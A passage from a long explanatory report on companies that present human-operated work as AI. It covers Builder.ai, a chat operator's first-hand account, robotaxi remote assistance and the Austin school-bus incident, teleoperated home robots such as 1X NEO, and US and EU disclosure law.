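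Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building an app easy with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, collapsed in May 2025. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India*, repeated a claim then spreading across the press that the company had hired 700 engineers to pose as the chatbot. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, also repeated the claim, but retracted it a week later in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) after talking to former Builder.ai engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer's fuller account, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, reports that the claim was untrue.

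Former engineers might want to defend their reputations, but they were there, and Orosz had to admit an error to publish what they told him. The original story also has a practical problem, because seven hundred people would have had to read requests, write code and answer as a chatbot quickly enough that customers did not notice. The researchers in Schlögl's interviews struggled to hide the delay even when one trained operator was answering one participant.

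In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was done by AI, and that human engineers did most of the work. This charge is weaker than the claim that its engineers impersonated a chatbot, but it has better support. Headlines in 2025 treated the two as the same, although a company that employs engineers to write customers' apps is an ordinary software business, with inflated marketing if the marketing was inflated.

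The investigations into Builder.ai were about money. Combs (2025), in *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*, quotes a former employee who said that prosecutors in Manhattan were looking into inflated sales and "round tripping", which usually means companies trading in a circle so that each can report more revenue. Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) adds that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, who called himself "Chief Wizard", lost his post as chief executive as investors grew suspicious. In April 2026, Coyle and Rubenfeld's *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* reported allegations in India that he had received millions of dollars in laundered funds. These allegations are serious but unproven, and none concerns people posing as software. The company's failure therefore does not support the story about the 700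 engineers, though readers may well have thought it did.

### What the operators describe

Presto's agents and nate's contractors appear in the official records only as an expense or as something the companies concealed. *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) is a rare first-hand account. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, trained for air cargo work, could not find a job in it, and took up labelling data in Nairobi. He describes also working as a "text chat operator" for a company called New Media Services. The advertisement promised "interactive and creative communication" with subscribers, but the job involved conducting romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities.

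He typically had three to five personas open at once. On one day he might play a 24-year-old lesbian student from California and a 30-year-old gay man from Florida. Several workers shared each persona across shifts, so he often took over a conversation that had run for days and had to continue it without letting the user notice the change. He had to work out from the earlier messages who he was supposed to be, sometimes including the persona's race or gender.

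The company paid five US cents per message and set a minimum message length. A dashboard counted the messages as workers sent them. Applicants had to type at least 40 words a minute. At that speed, someone typing 20-word messages without stopping would send 120 an hour and earn six dollars, but no one could do this because workers also spent unpaid time reading the histories and waiting for replies.

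The company also measured response time, user engagement and the continuity of the conversations. Workers who fell behind could expect warnings, fewer assignments or dismissal. They could not skip or refuse a conversation. Asia, a married man active in his church, hated having to respond as a willing woman to men who asked him for sex. He had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to apply, and it kept him from telling his wife what he did. She thought he handled technical support requests.

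Asia interviewed seven colleagues for his report. One told him that the work had destroyed her sense of her own morals and affected her service in the church. Another said a partner had left and taken their two-year-old son. In 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Asia describes insomnia, post-traumatic stress and a loss of sexual feeling, which he links to this job and to his daytime job labelling pornography. Because he did both, the effects of the two jobs can't be separated in either account.

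He never learned what the users thought he was. Some asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed meant to catch a bot. When he later read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was probably using his messages to train one. Then he wondered whether he had been impersonating one for users who believed they had bought an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend. The company never clarified. Both could be true, because a company can save an operator's messages as training data regardless of what its customers believe.

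A third possibility fits his evidence at least as well. Users may have thought they were writing to Maria, a 28-year-old nurse. Asia suspected that some came from dating sites, where people have good reason to ask whether a profile is a bot. A company selling conversations with fake women would also hide the handovers between shifts and test its workers to make sure they weren't using bots, as this company did. If so, the company lied about who was answering but didn't claim the replies were automated, and the case is closer to romance fraud than to nate.

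Later accounts omit some of this uncertainty. Asia's preface describes his tasks as impersonating and training AI companions, while the body of the report presents this as a suspicion. 404 Media calls him the human labour behind AI sex bots. His testimony is strong on the pay, the rules and the work's effect on him, because he experienced these directly, but he had little more evidence than an outsider about what the customers believed. He is now a campaigner, as secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, and his testimony comes from a project that aims to publicise workers' demands. Those facts bear more on which stories get told than on whether this one is accurate.

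Operators in research have the advantage of a clear role. Kelley knew what machine he was imitating, and Khadpe's customer-support workers had training and a fixed set of responses. An operator who doesn't know whether he is playing a program or a person can't judge what he owes the user. Users told Asia about their divorces and their fear of dying alone. If they thought they were confiding in software, they were wrong about who would read their messages, and the worker who might have warned them didn't know whether the role was a program or a person.

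### Reviewers and people who answer openly

Reviewing an AI product's answers is different from secretly writing them. A 2026 report described contractors who read people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. They only reviewed finished answers, so it would be true to say that ChatGPT wrote them automatically. Users could still object that people they didn't know about had read their private messages, which might include medical worries.

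ChatTJB tells users that people answer their messages. Its operators do the whole task, as nate's contractors did on the government's account, but the service doesn't claim to be autonomous. Users can decide what to type knowing that a person will read it. The use of human reviewers for ChatGPT raises a privacy question but involves no false claim about automation. Nate's shoppers, if the charges are right, faced both problems, since a contractor who completed a purchase by hand would have had to handle the buyer's address and probably the payment details. The government has charged Saniger only with deceiving investors.

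### How these cases came to light

The known cases are a skewed sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how common the practice is. Nate's troubles became public because journalists found sources, and Presto explained its agents in detail only after a regulator had started asking. Asia wrote his report after he had left. A company that hid its operators, automated the work before anyone looked and never misled an investor would not appear in these records, and neither would one that failed quietly in its first year.

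Enforcement records are also slanted. The SEC acts when investors may have lost out, so its documents are precise about fundraising dates and vague about wages. A company that settles agrees to the text of the order, usually with a financial reason to end the matter, so the findings are well documented but have not been tested by cross-examination. An indictment presents the prosecution's best case. Both kinds of document quote what a company wrote, so they are better evidence of what it wrote and when than of what its executives meant.

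Press reports can cover companies that no regulator has investigated, but their errors can spread quickly. The Builder.ai story spread worldwide within days, and the correction came from a specialist newsletter. When a source is anonymous, readers can't tell whether "reviewed" meant checking a bill or labelling a video, and the reporter may not have known either. A company that issues a denial may have the facts but withhold them. Amazon, for example, knew the real number and chose not to publish it.

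Workers know what they typed and what they earned, but they rarely see the customer's interface, the contracts between the companies or the share of tasks that never reached them. An operator who handles 100 orders in a shift may conclude that the machine does nothing, even if it processed another 900 without help. That conclusion would have been correct for Presto's agents but not for the pilot's.

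The company usually already has a figure for how much of the work is automated, and that figure would resolve most of these disputes. Once Presto decided to disclose the share of orders its human agents handled, it was able to do so within weeks. According to prosecutors, Nate had its automation rate on a dashboard the whole time.

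## Robotaxis and home robots with remote human help

Waymo also records how often its robotaxis request help from a person, by city, time of day and mileage, so that it can staff each shift adequately. In February 2026 it told Senator Edward Markey that this figure was confidential. Unlike Presto, which once hid its human help, Waymo and its competitors describe theirs in blog posts, videos and letters to Congress, but they withhold how much of it their cars receive.

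That month Markey asked seven companies the same 14 questions: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the replies together, beginning with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The letters describe the work in unusual detail, although the companies wrote them to defend it.

### How a car gets help

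According to Waymo's letter, the driving software starts remote assistance by sending a question to a shared pool of agents when a car meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. The question goes to a free agent with the right certification. Simple questions are about whether a cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones are about finding a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while the agent reviews the scene and enters an answer, and most of the time it resolves the question before the answer arrives. If it still needs the answer, it checks the advice against current conditions and uses or rejects it. The agent then returns to the pool. The exchange takes seconds on average.

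Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl, then send an agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving, in which a distant person controls the car's movement directly. Its staff can take over a car moving at 2 miles per hour or less and drive it at up to 10. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can also move a car forwards or backwards a short distance, reboot its systems, or change its destination.

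The line between remote help and remote driving is less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that looks a lot like Tesla's nudge. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent could prompt it to creep off the road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

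Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. A remote driver sees a slightly old picture, and their commands arrive late. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres between an event and the earliest possible response, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 35 miles per hour, with 250 milliseconds each way, it travels almost 8 metres. When an agent only gives advice, the software still brakes and steers, so a late answer should normally delay the car rather than cause a crash.

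### What seven companies told the senator

None of the seven companies gave an intervention rate, and their reasons differed. The delays below come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which also collected figures that some companies had left out of their letters.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Network delay, one way | Reply on how often people help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
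| Aurora | No | Not given | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Confidential, and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Gave a breakdown by type, but no rate |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Withheld operational details as sensitive |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | Left the question out of its reply |
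| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Confidential, but falling per mile |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 ms | Did not address it |

Motional's breakdown of its remote interactions by type does not show how often they occur. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of the interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022. If the 10 that did not involve obstacles stayed constant, the total has since fallen to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, the other kinds have grown from 10 to 94. The percentages fit both cases, but the first is more likely because Motional says its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles.

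Waymo said it withheld its rate because competitors could use it to track its engineering progress, and because the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the software, since the car resolves most of them alone. The second reason has some force because a request the car withdraws a second later is hardly an intervention. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and the objection doesn't apply to that number. The concern about competitors is more plausible for a breakdown by city and type of problem than for a single national figure.

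May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers could mislead because no standard defines them. That is true, and the old dispute about Waymo's disengagements is an example. But the lack of a standard is at least as good a reason to agree on a definition as to withhold the numbers.

The senator's staff objected most strongly to Waymo's overseas agents. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that both delays are about as long as the blink of an eye, that network quality matters more than distance, and that it trains overseas agents on local US road rules. Only American staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

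The extra 100 milliseconds probably matters little when an average exchange takes seconds. The missing licence is a better objection, because agents interpret street scenes, and the meaning of a sign or signal depends on local law. Waymo's training may make up for that, but outsiders can't judge without error rates for the two groups.

The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, visited a site for several days, and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of advice rather than driving. As Waymo describes it, the audit covered training and practice, not how often the cars need help.

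The companies also differ in how much access their remote agents have to passengers. Motional says its agents cannot access cameras or microphones inside the car. Waymo's agents may check whether a cabin is occupied or clean, presumably by looking inside. Tesla's staff can talk to riders who ask for help.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, which means approaching drivers must stop under Texas law. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what followed from video.

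The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff cited this case against them. The software can check some advice. For example, if an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. In this case, the software had sent the agent a factual question that it could not answer confidently, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. The car had already stopped, which was correct, and without an answer it might have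 kept waiting.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain this mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain it, because the bus had its signals on throughout. The agent may have misread the picture, or the picture may not have shown the signals clearly. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which could push them to answer quickly, but nothing in the investigators' account suggests that this agent hurried.

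The driving software can also pass a stopped school bus illegally without bad advice from a remote agent. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December for a software update, a month before the Oltorf Street incident. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another illegal pass on 25 March. It isn't clear whether remote agents contributed to the incidents other than the one on Oltorf Street.

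Markey had also asked each company to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo answered on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, and called that information confidential. Investigators made the agent's wrong answer public two weeks later. Motional said remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

### What 70 agents could be doing

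Since the companies won't publish a rate, outsiders have to work from staffing. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were on the road and each of the 70 agents on duty dealt with one car at a time, the agents could attend to at most

70 ÷ 3,000 = 2.3 percent

of the time the cars spent driving.

That ceiling is too low, because the cars cannot all be driving all the time. Three thousand cars running around the clock would log 504,000 hours a week. Waymo reports just over four million miles a week, so they would average only about 8 miles per hour. If they average 15 miles per hour with stops, which is a guess, they drive about 267,000 hours a week, or roughly 1,600 cars at any moment, and the ceiling rises to 4.4 percent. At 20 miles per hour, it would be 5.9 percent.

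Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* concludes from the staffing that the software handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input. This doesn't follow, because the agents' 11,760 hours a week allow very different numbers of answers:

| If each answer takes | Most answers the agents could give in a week | At most one answer every |
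| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 4.2 million | 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 1.4 million | 2.8 miles |
| 5 minutes | 141,000 | 28 miles |

If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents could give three or four answers on every paid ride, or one answer per hundred rides and wait for work most of the day.

The agents' tasks also vary a lot in length. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Such work takes up agents' time but doesn't indicate how often the software gets confused. The count of 70 also excludes staff who go out to stranded cars.

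Calculating an intervention rate would require counting, over the same miles, how many questions the software sent, how many of them people answered before the car had resolved the issue, and how many answers changed what the car did. The share of rides with no human action would be even more useful to a passenger or an investor. Waymo calls its driving system "fully autonomous", which by its account is true of the steering and braking. Most rides may also finish without human help, but that doesn't follow from Waymo's description.

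The staffing figures are also from February, when Waymo served six cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was putting cars into 15 cities and that the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, but new cities could temporarily raise the rate, so the ratio may now be higher or lower than 43 cars per agent.

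### Robots on stage and on video

A robotaxi company can share one human agent among dozens of cars because the cars drive themselves between requests for help. A humanoid robot that can't do a task alone may need an operator for as long as the task lasts.

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a launch event in California. Press reports soon revealed that people were remotely controlling much of what the robots did. The event resembled a Wizard of Oz study, with journalists providing the debriefing. Such a demonstration still shows that a robot's hands, joints and balance are good enough for a person to pour a drink by remote control, but it shows very little about whether software could do the same.

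Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular robot videos by six makers on 28 October 2026 for any statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three had one, all from the American company Figure, and one by AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five had none, three of them by Boston Dynamics and one each by Unitree and UBTECH. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None of the videos disclosed when a person was in control.

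Ten videos are a small, hand-picked sample, and a missing label doesn't prove that a person was steering. Unitree had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" a few weeks earlier, so it labels some videos and not others. A missing label is still a reason for caution, because a company whose robot did something difficult by itself has good reason to mention it.

In its October 2025 launch video for NEO, a humanoid robot meant for homes, 1X instead captioned the scenes in which software was in control. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, confirmed on X that everything captioned that way was "100% autonomous". The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee picked out two such scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes. Viewers had to infer that a person might be operating the robot in the other scenes.

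Labeling a robot as either autonomous or remotely controlled also leaves out movements that engineers programmed in advance. Parts of 1X's July 2026 video of NEO's new hands were either preprogrammed or remotely controlled, according to a Wired interview relayed in 钟 (2026), *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*. A preprogrammed robot has no operator during filming, but it couldn't change a light bulb that somebody had moved.

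An accurate "autonomous" label on a video applies only to that recording. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without resets or human intervention. This shows that the software can do the task, but not how many attempts it took to get a good one. Figure provided a better measure in September 2026, when it tested a newer version in 30 homes that were new to the robot. It counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for a version without the company's pretraining on human video.

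By Figure's own measure, the robot succeeded 56 percent of the time, so someone who gave it five similar tasks in a new home could expect it to finish two or three. Figure chose the tasks and judged the results, but it stated what it counted, which makes its success rate more useful than any of the robotaxi companies' replies on the same subject.

### A remote worker inside NEO

1X sells its home robot NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. It opened orders in October 2025 for US deliveries starting in 2026. The company advertises remote operators as part of the product. Its description, as quoted by Token Runner, begins "NEO works autonomously by default." If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to "guide it". Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

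When The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, an operator in another room wore a headset and used controllers to move the robot through its chores. Fortune (2025) also reported that customers would book sessions in an app and a remote operator would do the work. For a car, this would be called remote driving. 1X's word "guide" sounds more like the advice a Waymo agent gives, so a buyer who reads only 1X's sentence could think the robot does the laundry itself while an expert advises it.

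A year later, the robots still relied on operators. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026, under operator control at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described a robot already on sale that was controlled by an operator wearing a headset. Børnich had said at the launch that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but would promise only what already worked.

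The operator can see and hear everything the robot can. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the operators work at 1X's headquarters in California. Owners choose when sessions happen and which chores they cover. They can close off rooms, and the software may be able to blur people, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, says a light on the robot's ear shows when somebody is watching.

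These controls protect the person who set them, but a visitor, child or cleaner in the same house hasn't agreed to anything and may not know what the glowing ear means. The operator may be as well hidden from them as in a laboratory experiment.

Operators also produce training data. The Journal explained that recordings of remotely controlled chores teach the software to do them, much as Motional reuses the plans its agents have approved. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who places a pre-order confirms that they have read and accepted the privacy policy. Many buyers will therefore have consented months before they can see what a remote session in their home is like.

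In its description, 1X doesn't say what share of chores needs an operator. BGR guesses that anything longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. If that is roughly right, "autonomously by default" could be accurate and still mislead buyers. For example, if NEO did 40 half-minute jobs in a week, such as opening the door or fetching a cup, and an operator did five 45-minute chores, NEO would complete 40 of the 45 tasks, or 89 percent, unassisted. But it would work on its own for only 20 of 245 minutes, about 8 percent, which is the more useful figure for a buyer who wants the laundry done.

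If an operator cost 1X $20 an hour, which is an assumption, 25 hours of sessions a month would use up the $499 rental fee. 1X would then have to limit the sessions, charge more, or get the software to take over, and its choice would affect customers who rent the robot for its operators.

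## What the law requires companies to disclose

1X and the robotaxi companies acknowledge their remote operators, but no general law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to disclose that a person helps operate its AI. Most existing duties come from older rules about deceiving investors or consumers and about handling personal data, so they depend on what the company has claimed and what the operator can see.

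A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. A company charges $15 a month for an assistant that answers messages and books appointments. Its website calls the assistant fully automatic, but a contractor abroad types every message.

### Investors

When a company raises money by selling shares, Section 17(a)(2) of the US Securities Act of 1933 forbids it to make false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if that makes the company's other statements misleading. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under a later law, has almost the same wording. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

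Silence alone rarely breaks these rules. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements just by saying nothing, even about something investors would want to know, but does violate it by telling a half-truth. The court's example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents only that he had dessert.

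An automation rate can be a half-truth of this kind. According to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog about public companies, Presto's 95 percent rates covered orders completed without restaurant staff, "but not without any human involvement". Even if calculated correctly, such a rate misleads an investor who assumes the software handled those orders alone.

The SEC had evidence that the difference mattered to investors. One analyst would have considered it when rating the stock. An asset manager complained to a Presto employee that the company should have been open about having only one commercial deployment, and warned that anyone who learned this late was unlikely to invest.

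According to the SEC (2025), Presto violated Section 17(a)(2) and rules on accurate reporting and internal controls. A company can violate Section 17(a)(2) through carelessness, without meaning to deceive anyone. The rule on controls requires a public company to have procedures to keep its filings accurate. Presto had no such procedures from September 2022 to December 2024, and nobody there was formally responsible for accuracy. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, this may be the SEC's first AI-washing case against a company that files public reports.

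The rules also cover private companies, which is why the founder of nate could be charged. If the invented company told a venture fund that 98 percent of its messages went out without a customer correcting them, the figure could be accurate and still mislead the fund if it took the figure as a measure of how well software performed. The company would have a better defence if it gave the fund only its revenue, although the fund would probably have read its website.

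### Consumers in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceiving consumers. In a policy statement that drew together its earlier cases, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for deception:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that it misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its sales at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
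3. It is material, which here means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

The invented assistant meets all three. "Fully automatic" is false, and a reasonable customer would take it to mean that nobody types the messages. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, reasoning that a business would not advertise something it thought customers didn't care about. So the company could not easily defend itself by citing Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's finding that people hardly minded a false boast about AI.

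The company could still be liable even if it argued that everyone knows AI products involve people somewhere. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC does not hold sellers liable for every misunderstanding, such as a shopper's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A sentence in the terms of service about "human quality specialists" probably wouldn't protect the company, because fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A seller can also break the law by making first contact through a deceptive claim, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

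Deception is harder to prove when a company's claims are vague. If the website never used the word "automatic" but gave the assistant a robot's face, the FTC would judge the overall impression. It would infer that the impression of automation was material if it had evidence that the company intended it, such as an instruction telling contractors to type like a bot. If the website offered only "an assistant", the FTC might need evidence of what customers expected, and it accepts that a seller may leave out some facts that customers would find useful. A company selling a symptom checker would have less freedom to leave out its use of human operators than one selling a scheduling tool, because the FTC treats claims and omissions that significantly involve health as material.

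Drive-through customers have a weaker case, partly because of FTC policy. The agency looks closely before it acts over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, since sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to lie about them. That reasoning applies to whether the order is right, but not to whether a person typed it, because customers can't tell that from the food.

### Consumers in the European Union

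The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states enforce through national law, covers false claims and omissions in separate articles. Article 6 covers information that is false, or presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, about matters that include how a trader provides a service. A false claim that a service is "fully automatic" fits this closely. Article 7 covers a trader who leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision.

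Under both articles, the practice must also be likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The directive defines the term broadly to include deciding whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and deciding not to act. It therefore covers a subscriber's decision to keep a service that they would have cancelled had they known about the contractor.

If the invented company dropped the word "automatic" and said nothing about how the assistant worked, the outcome under Article 7 would depend on whether an average customer needs to know that a person reads the messages. The customer probably needs to know this for private correspondence but probably not for a lunch order. The experiments on self-disclosure would be useful evidence on this question.

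Article 12 lets courts and regulators require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, a power outsiders lack. They can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A regulator who doubted a claim that a product was "fully automatic" could ask for figures like the automation rate on nate's dashboard.

The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a restaurant chain that bought a drive-through system would have to rely on its contract and national law about dealings between businesses. The latest amendments, which have applied since 27 September 2026, are mostly about environmental claims. The European Commission is reviewing the directive as part of its work on digital fairness.

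### Why most of the cases protect investors

Regulators have acted to protect users of AI products, but seldom because a company hid a human operator. In a case that ended in 2025, the FTC required DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its software performed like a lawyer, and nobody alleged that lawyers were secretly doing the work.

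The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, comes closer to addressing hidden human operators. The agency accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and of burying in its terms of service and privacy policy the fact that people reviewed recordings. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million but denied breaking the law. The case sought to protect customers from unseen viewers, but it concerned privacy, and Ring had not marketed the reviewers' work as automated.

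No regulator seems to have acted on behalf of users over a supposed AI that was really a person. One reason is that users who got the right burger or appointment have no reason to complain, and most never find out. Investors find out when the company collapses, and they have lost a specific amount that a lawyer can cite in a complaint. Companies also make their claims to investors in dated documents, often with percentages.

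The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its most direct way to win refunds in court. The SEC can seek fines for a first offence, although it imposed none on Presto.

The label "AI washing" does little to correct the imbalance, because it isn't a legal category. In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) sorts the practice into types, including advertising a service as fully autonomous when it depends on human help and failing to disclose that people review the output. A lawyer would have to treat the first as a false claim and the second as an omission, which is usually much harder to prove.

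### The EU AI Act works in one direction

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, a duty that since 2 December has also covered systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

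Article 50 does not require a company to tell people that a human is behind a supposed AI. Article 50(1) does not apply to the invented assistant, because no AI is taking part in the conversation. Only consumer law forbids the company from lying to its customers by telling them "You are interacting with an AI system", the wording that the European Commission (2026) suggests in its guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a company that sends some replies from software and others from people must disclose which ones are AI-generated. It need not disclose AI drafts that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the customer's main contact. Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, add that the person must assess each draft, not just copy and paste it. Julie Desk's operators, who approved every email, might have met that standard. If so, customers would have had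 no right under Article 50(1) to learn that software drafted the replies or that a person read them.

In the drive-through arrangement, the synthetic voice that confirms the order probably needs a machine-readable mark as AI-generated audio, but the company does not have to disclose that a worker typed the order.

Under the guidelines, an AI system should disclose what it is whenever someone asks, but they do not mention a contractor who is asked the same question while posing as a machine.

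US bot laws also apply to bots that pass as human. California's, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose activity is all or almost all automatic, so an account that a contractor secretly operates doesn't count as a bot.

The guidelines could still serve as a model for a rule about disclosing human operators, because their reasoning does not depend on the hidden party being a machine. They treat a notice as insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions or is as vague as "Services on this website use AI". They also recommend repeated reminders where people may form attachments or share sensitive information.

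People who build an AI system solely for scientific research need not disclose it, for instance when they are testing whether participants can tell it from a human. They must disclose it once they also use the system for something else. Companies that test a product on the public under real-world conditions are not exempt.

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 in July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their application until they are formally adopted in every official language. By 5 November, the Commission had posted every language version except the Romanian. Article 50 binds companies whether or not the guidelines apply.

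### When the operator sees personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring what Article 50 leaves out. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data must tell people who will receive it, by name or at least by category. A contractor that works on the company's instructions counts as a recipient, so the invented company has to mention the firm that employs its typist. It could avoid this particular duty by hiring the typist itself, because the EU Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a Finnish bank that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not recipients.

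If the contractor is outside the EU, the company must also disclose that it intends to transfer data there and what legal safeguard it relies on. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treats it as a transfer when a separate firm abroad can view the data on a screen, even if the data stays on a European server. Unless the EU has recognised the other country's data protection as adequate, the company will usually need a contract with standard clauses approved by the EU.

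A privacy policy that says "We may share your data with trusted service providers" names a category of recipient, but probably not specifically enough. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, companies should name recipients by default. Those that give only categories should specify the type of business, its sector and its location, and avoid vague words such as "may". For example, "a typing contractor in the Philippines" would meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Austria's postal service, that people who ask are usually entitled to the recipients' actual names.

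Even a precise privacy policy can leave users deceived. It might list a "customer support contractor in the Philippines" while the chat window shows a robot's face, and a customer who saw both would have no reason to connect them. The GDPR also requires companies to handle data fairly and transparently, and a regulator could reasonably find that falsely claiming that a product is autonomous violates this requirement. If the company relies on consent, the consent must be informed, and someone who believes that only software reads their messages has not knowingly agreed to let a person read them.

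If 1X sold NEO in Europe, visitors whom an operator could see would also be entitled to information about who was watching and why.

US law requires companies to disclose less. Virginia's privacy law, for example, requires them to list the categories of third parties that receive personal data, but a contractor that handles the data on a company's behalf doesn't count as a third party. The FTC's test of deception covers some of what these laws leave out, and its complaint against Ring suggests that the agency also considers a disclosure deep in a privacy policy inadequate.

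### Remote vehicle operators

Rules on driverless vehicles regulate operators more directly than any other law. The rules aim to protect other road users and emergency crews, so they cover where operators are located, what licence they hold and how quickly they respond.
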